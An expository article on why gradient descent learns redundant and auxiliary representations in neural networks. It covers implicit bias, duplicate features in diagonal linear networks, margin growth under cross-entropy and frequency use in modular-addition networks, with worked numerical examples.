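# Why gradient descent learns auxiliary and redundant representations

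## What it means to learn more than the loss requires

A neural network learns a redundant or auxiliary representation when its internal activity encodes more than its training objective requires. Researchers have found trained networks with several copies of one feature, several circuits that do the same job, and information that never affects the output. These arise during training without anyone designing them, and explaining them starts with what training does and does not determine about a network.

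### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a function built from layers. Each unit, or neuron, in a layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs and usually passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The layers between the input and output are called hidden layers. The weights start at random values, and training adjusts them to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are.

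The usual training method is gradient descent. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, writes one step as θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η∇L(θₜ₋₁). Here θ is the list of all the weights, L is the loss, ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes the same step using a small random batch of data. The rule changes each weight according to how the loss responds to that weight at that moment, and nothing in it refers to features.

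Modern networks often have far more weights than training examples (overparameterisation), so many different settings of the weights reach the same lowest loss. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that once the training error is zero, the loss no longer distinguishes between these solutions. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some of them rather than others without explicit instruction. In linear regression, gradient descent ends at the solution closest to the starting weights. Implicit bias can also depend on choices that seem purely practical, such as the step size, whose effect Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026) calculate for one simple family of networks in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*.

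A representation is the pattern of activity that an input produces in a layer. A feature is a property of the input that the representation encodes, often as a direction in the space of activities. Researchers disagree about whether a feature must also affect what the network does. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, reserve the term for structures that causally affect the network's behaviour. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, count any part of the activity that the property's value predicts, whether or not the network uses it. A study of surplus features needs the wider definition because the narrower one excludes unused information.

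### One output, many hidden layers

Suppose a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, has to output x₁. Its hidden layer copies both inputs, and its final layer (the readout) gives the first hidden unit a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0. For the input (3, 5), the hidden layer holds (3, 5) and the output is 3. If the first hidden unit instead computes x₁ + x₂, the hidden layer holds (8, 5), and readout weights of 1 and −1 give 8 − 5 = 3 again. This works for every input because (x₁ + x₂) − x₂ = x₁.

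This is a case of a general rule. Let W₁ be the matrix of weights into the hidden layer and W₂ the matrix out of it, with no nonlinear function between them. For any invertible matrix Q,

W₂W₁x = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x.

The first layer applies Q and the second undoes it, so the loss does not change. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) shows that the same cancellation is exact in attention, the component that moves information between positions in a Transformer. Transformers are the architecture behind most language models. Attention multiplies the query and key weight matrices together, so an invertible map on one cancels against its inverse on the other.

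An invertible linear map rearranges a layer without changing what a linear readout can recover from it. But the loss also doesn't determine which information the layer encodes. In the original version of the example, the second hidden unit doesn't affect the output. Setting its incoming weights to zero changes the hidden layer to (3, 0) but leaves the output at 3. The two networks therefore have equal loss, although only the original encodes x₂.

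Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the full set of lowest-loss solutions for two-layer linear networks. They distinguish input directions that matter for the targets from those that vary in the training data but do not matter. The first layer can pass on the irrelevant directions almost freely, as long as the readout can cancel any interference. They could even choose weights that solved the task while making the hidden representations of a set of items, plotted together, form the shape of an elephant. Also requiring the smallest total squared weights removes the irrelevant directions from the hidden representations.

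Nonlinear functions limit how a layer's activity can be transformed without changing the network's output. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) calculated that a later layer can undo an invertible map after a ReLU only if the map reorders the neurons, rescales each one by a positive factor, or does both. They tested this on a small image classifier by transforming one layer, freezing the network up to that point and retraining the rest. A random rotation reduced accuracy significantly more than a random reordering with rescaling.

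ReLU networks can still have surplus neurons. Braun and colleagues list two ways to add neurons without changing the output. One is to insert a neuron whose outgoing weights are zero, and the other is to duplicate a neuron and halve the outgoing weights of both copies. Their analysis covers which solutions exist. It assumes no particular training method, so it doesn't establish which of those solutions gradient descent reaches.

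### Four kinds of surplus

The duplicated neuron is the plainest kind: several copies of one feature. Either copy could do the whole job if its outgoing weights doubled.

A network can also learn two different features that each predict the label. For example, a classifier that separates photographs of ripe bananas and ripe tomatoes could use either colour or shape. A network that encodes both has more than it needs, but the features are not copies, since a green tomato has the same shape as a ripe one and a different colour. Copies and alternative predictors are both redundant features, because removing one need not raise the best achievable loss when another carries the same useful information.

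Models can also encode information that is irrelevant to the label, rather than redundant with other features. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Yet a separate classifier using one such model's sentence representations could tell past from present in new sentences 82.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 82.9% for a model trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information probably came from the word vectors, which had already been trained elsewhere. When models started from random word vectors instead of pretrained ones, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

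Finally, information can be useless for the current output but useful for a later one. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) built a toy task to isolate this case in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. A small Transformer reads a sequence one token at a time (in a language model, a token is a word or a piece of one) and predicts each next token. The first half of the sequence is random, and the second half repeats whichever token was most frequent in the first. While the model is reading the first half, knowing the most frequent token so far does not help it predict the next one, which is random. In the second half, the most frequent token from the first half is always the correct prediction. Like tense in the sentence task, the most frequent token so far is an auxiliary feature, meaning one that the current output does not need.

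### Required by which standard?

Whether a feature is surplus depends on the goal. *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions* (Zhang and Bottou, 2023) makes this precise. For a set of features Φ, let C*(Φ) be the lowest expected loss that a linear classifier can reach using Φ. If adding a feature leaves C* unchanged, the set already contained all of that feature's useful information. C* is defined for one distribution of data, so colour and shape may be interchangeable on the training photographs but not on new ones.

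A classifier that already answers correctly can still lower its loss. Suppose there are two possible answers, and let m be the score the classifier gives the correct one, positive when it is right. The usual logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), keeps falling as m grows. If colour alone gives m = 2, the answer is right and the loss is about 0.127. If shape adds another 2, the answer stays the same but the loss drops to about 0.018. Shape isn't needed to get the right answer or to reach the lowest achievable loss, since a larger weight on colour would do as well. But at the current weights, relying more on shape lowers the loss, so gradient descent increases that reliance.

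Weight decay, a penalty that shrinks all the weights a little at every step, can either discourage or favour surplus features. In the network that outputs x₁, the weight that copies x₂ into the hidden layer now adds to the penalty without reducing the loss. With colour and shape, the penalty can favour the surplus feature. If each supplies a signal of size 1, the network can reach a score of 2 with a single weight of 2, whose square is 4, or with two weights of 1, whose squares add up to 2.

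Whether a language model learns more than the loss requires depends largely on whether one counts the loss at a single token or over the whole sequence. Rofin and colleagues call a feature useless for next-token prediction if some optimal predictor of the next token at that position does without it. But training minimises the loss over all positions together, and attention lets later positions use what the network computed at earlier ones. In their second toy task, the first half of the sequence is again random, and the second half repeats whichever token most often followed the token "A" in the first. A two-layer model has to record at each position in the first half whether the preceding token was "A", so that its second layer can later look up the positions where it was. This record doesn't help predict the next random token, but the model needs it to minimise the loss over the whole sequence.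 When the researchers stopped the loss at later positions from influencing what the model computed at earlier ones, the model failed to learn the task.

### What the measuring tools can show

The most common tool is the linear probe. A researcher freezes the network, records its activity on many inputs and trains a linear model to predict some property from that activity. A successful probe shows that the property can be predicted from the activity, but not that the network uses it, as the tense experiment shows. Barez and colleagues add that a probe may pick up something merely correlated with the property, and that a powerful enough probe can fit noise. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and see how much worse it does. A failed probe is also hard to interpret, because the network may encode the property in a form that a linear model cannot recover.

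Lampinen and colleagues measured the variance a feature explains by fitting a regression from the feature's value to the network's activity and reporting the share of the variation in activity that it accounts for. This share can be a misleading measure of the feature's importance. They trained networks to report an easy feature (the value of one input) and a hard one (whether the sum of four other inputs is odd). The networks learned both perfectly, and each feature was needed for exactly one output, yet the easy one explained far more of the variance. A neuron's variance can also change without affecting the output. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 increases its variance a hundredfold but leaves the output the same.

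Ablation tests whether a network uses one of its parts by switching that part off and watching what changes. If performance drops, the network depended on that part, provided the intervention did not damage something else. But Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged performance does not show that information went unused, since a redundant representation or another pathway may have preserved the behaviour.

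Ablating neurons without refitting the readout is a seriously limited test for surplus features. Suppose two copies of a neuron each add 1 to the score of the correct answer, and nothing else contributes. Switching off either copy lowers the score from 2 to 1, which leaves the answer correct but raises the loss from 0.127 to 0.313. Switching off both lowers the score to 0, so the classifier can only guess. A researcher who ablates one neuron at a time will therefore conclude that neither matters if they check accuracy, but that both matter if they check the loss. Neither test establishes redundancy in Zhang and Bottou's sense, which depends on what a refitted readout could achieve. In this example, doubling the outgoing weight of the surviving copy returns the loss to 0.127.

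### Accumulating or discarding?

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of networks that draw the same image, such as a skull. In each pair, an open-ended evolutionary search produced one network and SGD trained the other. Because these networks map each point of the image to a colour, every neuron's activity can be displayed as a picture. The evolved network came close to a clean decomposition of the image, while the SGD network split single concepts into disconnected, redundant pieces. These networks are tiny, though, and the suggestion that large models have the same flaw remains a hypothesis.

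Zhang and Bottou argue that a single training run learns too few features, because optimisation has "no reason to accumulate features that do not incrementally improve the training performance". They trained the same image classifier ten times on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed, and joined the ten sets of final-layer features. This raised accuracy on ImageNet from 75.6% to 78.4%. On iNaturalist, a different set of images, a linear classifier trained on the joined features reached 49.7%, against 37.9% with the features of one run. Size explains only part of the gain, since four networks trained separately and then joined scored 46.6% on iNaturalist, while four joined from the start and trained as one scored 41.9%. Each run had evidently missed features that other runs found, which fits a wider literature on simplicity bias, the tendency of training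 to learn simple or strong features first and sometimes nothing else.

Part of the disagreement goes away if we distinguish copies of a feature from different features that predict the same target. A network can hold many copies of a few features and still lack features that another run would have found. But Zhang and Bottou's argument also applies to copies. They argue that a feature may not persist if the network already has the information it carries, because it doesn't improve training performance. Yet the duplicated pieces in Kumar and colleagues' networks did persist.

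## How gradient descent splits weight between duplicate features

Zhang and Bottou's argument implies that a second copy of a feature should gain little from training. We can check this by hand with a linear model that has two inputs and predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If both inputs and the target equal 1, any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly, including (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2). This example has one data point, but a whole dataset leads to the same weights if the inputs and the target all rise and fall in proportion.

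Starting from zero, gradient descent ends at (0.5, 0.5). To see why, take the loss to be half the squared error, ½(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ − 1)². One step of size η then adds

η(1 − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂) · (x₁, x₂)

to the weights. The number in front, the step size times the remaining error, is the same for both weights. With equal inputs, the two weights therefore grow by equal amounts and stay equal. While any error remains, increasing the second weight lowers the loss exactly as fast as increasing the first. The second copy becomes useless only when the fit is perfect, and by then it holds half the weight.

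Now let x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, so that the first input is a weaker copy of the second. With η = 0.1, the weights go from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.2), then to (0.15, 0.3) and (0.175, 0.35). The error halves at each step, and the weights approach (0.2, 0.4). At that limit, the weaker copy supplies 20% of the prediction and the stronger copy supplies 80%. In general, a copy's share is proportional to the square of its strength, because strength affects both how fast the weight grows and how much the weight then contributes. A copy with a tenth of the other's strength still supplies about 1% of the prediction.

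### Why the weights end at the smallest solution

Each endpoint is the solution that fits the data with the smallest Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Gradient descent also finds the smallest-norm solution for any linear model that has more weights than training examples, starts with all weights at zero and reaches zero squared error. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues, 2023) proves this by examining which weights the updates can reach.

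When a linear model is trained on squared error, the gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, with each input weighted by the model's error on it. Each gradient descent update is therefore also a weighted sum of the inputs. If the model's weights start at zero, they stay in the span of the data, which is the set of all such sums, no matter how many steps training takes.

Suppose training ends at weights w that fit every example, so that Xw = y, and let v be any other weights that also fit. Subtracting gives X(v − w) = 0, which means that v − w is at right angles to every training input. It is then also at right angles to w, because w is a sum of those inputs. By Pythagoras' theorem,

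‖v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v − w‖²,

so v is longer than w. In the example with x = (1, 2), the span is the line through (1, 2), and it meets the line of fitting weights only at (0.2, 0.4).

The proof holds for any step size, provided that training converges. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut give a step size below which training always converges. If the weights don't start at zero, the same reasoning shows that gradient descent reaches the solution closest to the starting weights among those that fit the data, so training doesn't change any part of the starting weights that the data do not affect. The logistic loss never reaches zero, and when gradient descent uses it to train a linear classifier on separable data, the weights instead tend towards the direction with the largest margin.

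Like weight decay, gradient descent favors solutions with a small sum of squared weights. Spreading weight evenly across identical features makes that sum smaller, so ten copies that share a total weight of 1 each end with a weight of 0.1.

### Squaring the weights changes the split

In a network with several layers, an input's effect on the output is a product of weights. The simplest version replaces each weight with a square, w = u², and trains u. This corresponds to a two-layer network in which each input has its own hidden unit, whose incoming and outgoing weights are equal.

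The slope of the loss with respect to u is the slope with respect to w multiplied by 2u, so a weight near zero barely moves. Let e be the remaining error, 1 − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂. With very small steps, a limit known as gradient flow, each weight follows

du/dt = 2exu, and therefore d(log w)/dt = 4ex.

The error is the same for both features, so the increase in log w over any stretch of training is proportional to x, the strength of the feature. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, then w₂ grows a hundredfold in the time w₁ grows tenfold.

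If both weights start at 0.0001 and w₁ grows by a factor g, then w₂ grows by g², and the model fits when 0.0001(g + 2g²) = 1. This gives g ≈ 70.5 and final weights of about (0.0070, 0.4965). The weaker copy now supplies 0.7% of the prediction, down from 20%. Only the parameterization of the weights has changed. The data are the same, and since both solutions have positive weights, so is the set of functions that fit them.

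### Large starts spread weight and small starts concentrate it

This model belongs to a family called diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own chain of weights. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out how the split depends on the size of the starting weights. They wrote each weight as a difference of two squares, u₊² − u₋², which allows it to become negative. They started both u₊ and u₋ at the same value α, so the network's output starts at zero however large α is.

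Applying their equations to the inputs (1, 2) gives the following shares.

| Starting size of each square (α²) | Share supplied by the weaker copy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9% |
| 0.1 | 16.2% |
| 0.01 | 6.7% |
| 0.0001 | 0.7% |
| 0.000001 | 0.07% |

When training starts from large values, the squares need to change by only a small percentage to fit the target. Exponential growth is almost linear over such a small change, so the split is close to that of the plain linear model. When training starts from small values, the weights have to grow many times over, and the stronger copy's weight becomes much larger than the other's.

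With many features and examples, Woodworth and colleagues proved that gradient flow, if it reaches a perfect fit, ends at the fitting weights that minimise

Q(w) = α² Σ q(wᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

This penalty describes an implicit bias and is not part of the loss. For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4, so a large α gives the solution with the smallest sum of squares. For large z, q(z) grows roughly like |z| log|z|, and as α shrinks towards zero, the solution approaches the one with the smallest sum of absolute values (the L1 norm).

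The two-feature example shows why these penalties lead to different solutions. With inputs (1, 2), the weights (0, 0.5) use only the stronger copy, while (0.2, 0.4) give the same output using both. The spread solution has the smaller sum of squares (0.20 versus 0.25), so minimising the Euclidean norm spreads the weight. Using the stronger copy alone gives the smaller sum of absolute values (0.5 versus 0.6), so minimising the L1 norm gives the weaker copy no weight. If the copies are identical, however, every split into non-negative weights, such as (1, 0) or (0.5, 0.5), has an absolute sum of 1, so the L1 norm doesn't determine the split.

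The large-start case is an example of lazy training, in which the network's initial features barely change, and the small-start case of rich training. Woodworth and colleagues showed that a moderately large α is enough to come close to the Euclidean solution, but that a two-layer diagonal network may need an exponentially small α to come close to the L1 solution. With three or more layers, the shift from the Euclidean to the L1 solution happens much more quickly as α shrinks. In their experiments with deep nonlinear networks, standard starting weights were on the edge of the lazy regime, which suggests that ordinary training lies between the two extremes.

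If each input has k parallel hidden units with random starting weights, the training regime depends on the size of the initial output multiplied by √k. A very wide network can therefore train lazily, and spread its weight across duplicate features, even if its initial output is tiny.

Spreading weight across many inputs hurts predictions on new data when only a few inputs matter. Gerbelot and colleagues describe a regression problem with 100 training examples and 1,000 inputs, of which only 5 affect the target. Gradient descent predicts new data well when the initial weights are small. With large initial weights, it fits the training examples equally well but predicts new data poorly, because it spreads the weight over inputs that correlate with the target only by chance in the training sample.

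These results assume gradient flow, but real training takes steps of finite size. For diagonal networks of any depth, Bartolomaeus and Rauhut showed that the same formula gives the final weights under finite steps, but with a shifted starting point. The shift is at most proportional to the largest step size.

### Whether identical copies stay tied

When each weight is written as w = u², identical copies have the same d(log w)/dt throughout training, so the ratio between their weights never changes. If the copies start with equal weights, they end at (0.5, 0.5), however small the starting weights are. If u starts at 0.010 for one copy and 0.009 for the other, the weights start in the ratio 1.23 to 1 and end at about 55% and 45% of the total.

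With a third layer, w = u³, and the difference between the two copies' values of 1/u stays fixed instead. The same two starting values give 1/u = 100 and 111.1, a gap of 11.1. By the end of training, the leading copy has u close to 1, so the other has 1/u close to 12.1 and a weight of about 0.0006. The copy that started with u 11% larger then supplies 99.9% of the prediction.

*Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks under Infinitesimal Initialization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result of this kind for diagonal networks with three or more layers. It treats early training as a race in which a feature's speed is its correlation with the remaining error, and the distance it has to cover depends on its starting weights. The feature that finishes first grows to a useful size while the others are still close to zero. For generic, tiny starting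 weights, training ends at the solution with the smallest *weighted* sum of absolute values, where each feature's penalty depends on its starting weights. Identical copies have the same speed but usually different distances, so one copy usually finishes before the others.

The starting weights can also determine which features are selected when the features are not copies. In one of their examples, with four features and two data points, the ordinary L1 norm selects the third and fourth features. Halving the penalty on the first feature changes the selection to the first and fourth. If something similar happens in larger networks, it would help explain why Zhang and Bottou's runs with different random seeds found different features. But the theorem holds in the limit as the starting weights approach zero, and the researchers used a starting scale of 10⁻⁶⁰ to approximate that limit in an experiment.

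### Depth alone does not concentrate weight

The concentration in these networks depends on their diagonal wiring. In a fully connected network, every input feeds every hidden unit. Vardi reports that two-layer linear networks of this kind reach the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, even when their initial weights are vanishingly small.

This happens because, as in the plain linear model, each update to a hidden unit's incoming weights is a multiple of the training input, here (1, 2). If those weights start near zero, they end up pointing almost exactly along (1, 2), and so does any combination of hidden units that the readout forms. The overall weights must then be close to (0.2, 0.4), so the weaker copy again supplies 20%. In a diagonal network, however, each input has its own chain of weights whose growth depends on its current size, so one input's lead over the other can compound.

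Nonlinear networks are harder to describe. Vardi notes that even for a single ReLU neuron trained on squared error, no penalty on the weights predicts in general which of the solutions that fit the data gradient flow will reach. The Euclidean norm is still a rough guide, because the solution reached has at most twice the smallest norm among those that fit.

### Gradient descent compared with random draws

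Since the wiring matters this much, gradient descent may contribute little. Researchers can test this by replacing it with Guess and Check, which repeatedly draws all the weights at random until a network fits the training data. The volume hypothesis holds that networks found this way would generalise well, because most of the weight settings that fit the training data also do well on new data. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) supports the hypothesis in one setting. It shows that when a narrow network generated the labels, only a small share of the networks that fit the training data generalise badly.

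*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) compares the two procedures on matrix factorisation. The task is to recover a hidden matrix from a few weighted sums of its entries, and the model is a product of weight matrices. The hidden matrix has low rank, meaning its rows are combinations of a few basic rows. Many matrices match the weighted sums, so recovering the right one depends on a bias towards low rank.

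One theorem shows that, for linear, tanh and similar activation functions, as the layers become wider, a random network that fits the measurements becomes no more likely to recover the rest of the matrix than a random network that ignores them. The entries of the product matrix become independent random numbers, so matching some measurements gives no information about the others. Gradient descent can do better, since an earlier theorem guarantees that it recovers the matrix in a two-layer linear network if it starts from small weights and the measurements are suitable.

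Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is usually close to rank one, so its rows are nearly multiples of a single row. If the hidden matrix also has rank one, almost any deep random network that fits the measurements will be close to it, so the bias comes from the architecture rather than from gradient descent. Alexander and colleagues proved that the probability of failure falls at least as fast as 1/depth.

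The experiments used 5 × 5 matrices of rank one and 15 measurements. In two-layer networks, random draws fell to chance level as width increased, while gradient descent did well at every width with linear and tanh activations and somewhat worse with a leaky ReLU. As depth increased to ten layers, the results of random draws approached those of gradient descent. The depth theorem covers only linear networks with a rank-one target and random weights rescaled to keep their product at a fixed size.

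The finding on width may not carry over to other networks. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in deep binary networks, randomly sampled solutions generalised better as width increased, while depth had mixed effects. The paper attributes its differences from earlier experiments to the networks and datasets used.

None of these studies measured how weight divides between duplicate features, but we can calculate it for the simple two-feature model. If we draw w₁ and w₂ from a standard normal distribution and keep only the pairs that add up to almost exactly 1, they average (0.5, 0.5), the same as gradient descent from zero. Individual pairs vary widely because fitting the sum doesn't limit the difference. A typical pair is (1.2, −0.2), in which the second copy partly cancels the first.

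Suppose each u in the squared model with inputs (1, 2) is instead drawn from a standard normal distribution. Among the draws that fit, the weaker copy supplies 47% of the prediction on average, compared with 0.7% for gradient descent from 0.0001. At this scale of random weights, squaring alone does not favour the stronger copy. Gradient descent concentrates weight on that copy because of how small weights grow during training. A much narrower distribution would also favour the stronger copy, because it makes fits with small weights relatively more likely, but almost no draws would fit.

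## Why classifiers keep adding features after every answer is right

With squared error, training stops changing the weights once the fit is exact. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss instead, which converts the network's scores into probabilities and takes minus the logarithm of the correct answer's probability. If the correct answer leads wrong answer j by a gap gⱼ, the loss on that example is

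log(1 + Σⱼ e^(−gⱼ)).

When there are two possible answers, this is the logistic loss from the colour-and-shape example. The loss for more than two answers also keeps falling as the gaps widen, without ever reaching zero.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied linear classifiers trained by gradient descent, assuming that some weights w* classify every training example correctly. A small move in the direction of w* raises the correct answer's score on every example, which lowers the loss, so the gradient is never zero at finite weights. Gradient descent drives the loss towards zero, but only by growing the weights without limit.

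Doubling all the weights of a linear classifier leaves its answers the same, so what matters is the direction in which the weights grow. Soudry and colleagues proved that after t steps

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1, and ρ(t) grows far more slowly than log t. The direction of ŵ is the one with the largest margin for its length.

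Classifiers keep adding features after every answer is right because of the exponential in the loss. An example with margin m contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−m). Suppose two examples have margins of 1 and 2. If the weights grow tenfold, the margins become 10 and 20, and the first example then contributes about 22,000 times as much to the gradient as the second. Late in training, only the examples with the smallest margins noticeably affect the weights, and each step raises those margins.

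The theorem holds for any starting weights, provided the data are separable, the step size is small enough and the loss is smooth with an exponential tail. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended the result to linear networks of any depth and to a wider family of losses, and showed that it fails for losses with heavier tails. The result also depends on the optimiser. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, the weights trained with Adam ended up pointing in a different direction.

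A linear classifier has the largest margin when it uses both colour and shape. If each supplies a signal of size 1, a weight vector of length 1 gives a margin of 1 using colour alone, but 1.41 using both equally. Suppose the weights start at (5, 0), so the classifier already gets every answer right from colour. Training adds the same amount, s, to both weights, making them (5 + s, s). Because s grows without limit, each feature's share of the score approaches one half, but extremely slowly. With steps of size 1, shape supplies a quarter of the score after about 11,000 steps and 40% after about 36 billion.

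Soudry and colleagues proved that this slowness is general, with the loss falling like 1/t while the distance to the best direction shrinks only like 1/log t. They also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. Its training error was already 0% by epoch 2,000 (an epoch is one pass through the data). Between then and epoch 4,000, the training loss still fell from 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ and the last layer's weights kept growing, but the error on held-out images barely changed, from 8.92% to 8.9%.

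### What carries over to deeper networks

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) proved a weaker result for networks in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^L, for some fixed L. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property, with L equal to the number of layers. Larger weights give larger margins, so Lyu and Li divided the smallest margin by the weight vector's length raised to the power L. Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training answer is right, a smoothed version of this normalised margin never decreases.

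The direction of the weights then approaches a stationary point, which satisfies the first-order conditions for maximising the normalised margin. Such a point always maximises the margin in a linear classifier but may not in a deep network, and Lyu and Li note that it is easy to construct examples where gradient descent ends with a smaller margin. Their theorem covers gradient flow for ReLU networks, and gradient descent with small steps for networks whose outputs are smooth functions of the weights. It excludes networks with bias terms, although the margin also kept rising in an image classifier that had them.

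So training keeps increasing the margin after every answer is right, and new features appear if they help increase it. Testing this requires a task in which the possible features are known exactly.

### One frequency is enough for modular addition

In modular addition, a network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and has to output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. Clock arithmetic is the case p = 12, where 9 + 5 gives 2. Studies of the task usually take p to be prime.

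One solution places the numbers around a circle and adds angles. The network gives each candidate answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

where the frequency k is a whole number from 1 to (p − 1)/2. The score is 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other, so any single frequency solves the whole task. The other frequencies are therefore redundant features, though not copies.

Extra frequencies still increase the margin. With p = 7 there are three frequencies, and the table lists the scores of wrong answers by their distance around the circle from the correct answer. The correct answer always scores 1.

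| Frequencies used | 1 away | 2 away | 3 away | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.38 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| k = 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.38 |
| Average of k = 1 and k = 2 | 0.20 | −0.56 | −0.14 | 0.80 |
| Average of all three | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 | 1.17 |

With only the frequency k = 1, the margin is 1 − cos(2π/7) = 0.38, because the nearest wrong answers score almost as well as the correct one. The other two frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers. Averaging all three cancels these high scores, so every wrong answer scores −1/6 and the margin rises to 1 + 1/6 = 1.17.

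When the cosines have a total amplitude of 5, using all three frequencies instead of one lowers the cross-entropy loss from 0.269 to 0.017, even though the answers are the same. As with colour and shape, a single frequency could reach the same loss if its amplitude grew, here to about 12.6.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, measured the same effect at p = 23, where there are 11 frequencies. They built networks with 128 neurons of fixed size and varied only how many frequencies the neurons covered. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four and 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all 11.

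### Why the largest margin needs every frequency

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* that one kind of network must use every frequency to reach the largest possible margin. The network has one hidden layer and squares each neuron's input, so a neuron contributes (uₐ + v_b)²w_c to the score of candidate c, where u and v are its incoming weights for the two numbers and w is its outgoing weights. If the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons, then in every solution with the largest margin, each active neuron uses a single frequency and every frequency has at least one neuron.

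The margin depends on the worst example and the best-scoring wrong answer, which makes it hard to maximise directly. The proof starts with an easier quantity, the correct answer's average lead over all wrong answers and all examples. This average is a sum of separate contributions from the neurons, so one can look for the best single neuron. A neuron's contribution is proportional to

Σⱼ û(j)v̂(j)ŵ(−j),

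where û(j) is the strength and phase of frequency j in the weights u (the phase is how far the wave is shifted), and likewise for v and w. Each term multiplies three strengths, so splitting a neuron between frequencies is wasteful. If two frequencies each get half of the squared weights, each product falls to about 35% of its former value, and together they contribute only 71% as much. The best neuron therefore uses one frequency, and all frequencies do equally well.

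The margin is the worst lead, so it can't exceed the largest possible average lead. A network reaches this upper limit only if all wrong answers tie on every example, which requires every frequency. In the table for p = 7, the wrong answers average −1/6 in every row, so the average lead is always 1.17, but the margin equals it only in the last row, where every frequency is present. Morwani and colleagues combined the best neurons into a network of 4(p − 1) neurons that reaches the limit, so any other network with the largest margin must reach it too.

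The trained networks came close to the predicted margin, with one frequency per neuron and every frequency present. The theorem does not cover ReLU networks trained with an ordinary penalty on squared weights, but the neurons in one such network had roughly 90% of their strength in one frequency.

The largest margin sometimes requires only some of the available features. Morwani and colleagues also studied networks that learn to combine the elements of other finite groups, such as the ways of rearranging five objects. In these networks, the counterparts of frequencies are irreducible representations, which are basic sets of matrices that multiply in the same pattern as the group's elements. For rearrangements of up to five objects, the largest margin requires all the nontrivial representations, but for some other groups it uses only a subset.

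These theorems also don't prove that ordinary gradient descent learns every frequency. Morwani and colleagues assumed that the training data contain every pair of numbers, and they measured weights with an unusual norm that adds up the cubes of the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. They connect their result to training through a theorem about the lowest point of a penalised loss as the penalty shrinks to zero, but training may not find that point. Lyu and Li's theorem is about training itself, but it uses the Euclidean norm and guarantees only a stationary point.

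### How training arrives at many frequencies

He et al. tracked the weights of a network with 512 ReLU neurons as they trained it on every pair of numbers for p = 23. Each neuron started with a random mixture of all 11 frequencies and ended with essentially one, and the neurons together covered all 11.

To explain this, they analysed neurons with squared activations and very small starting weights. Let α and β be the strengths of one frequency in a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, and let D be twice the incoming phase minus the outgoing phase. Early in training,

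dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D and dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D,

while a third equation moves D towards zero. A frequency grows fastest when its phases match and it is already strong. The frequency that starts with the best combination of strength and phase pulls ahead of the others in the same neuron, much as one copy overtook another in the three-layer diagonal network.

These equations contain no other frequency and no other neuron. While the weights are tiny, the network gives all answers nearly equal probability. At this stage, lowering the cross-entropy loss amounts to raising the average lead from Morwani and colleagues' proof, as He and colleagues showed. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) attribute the near-independence of the frequencies to the data, because the statistics that drive early learning are cyclic shifts, which a Fourier transform separates into frequencies.

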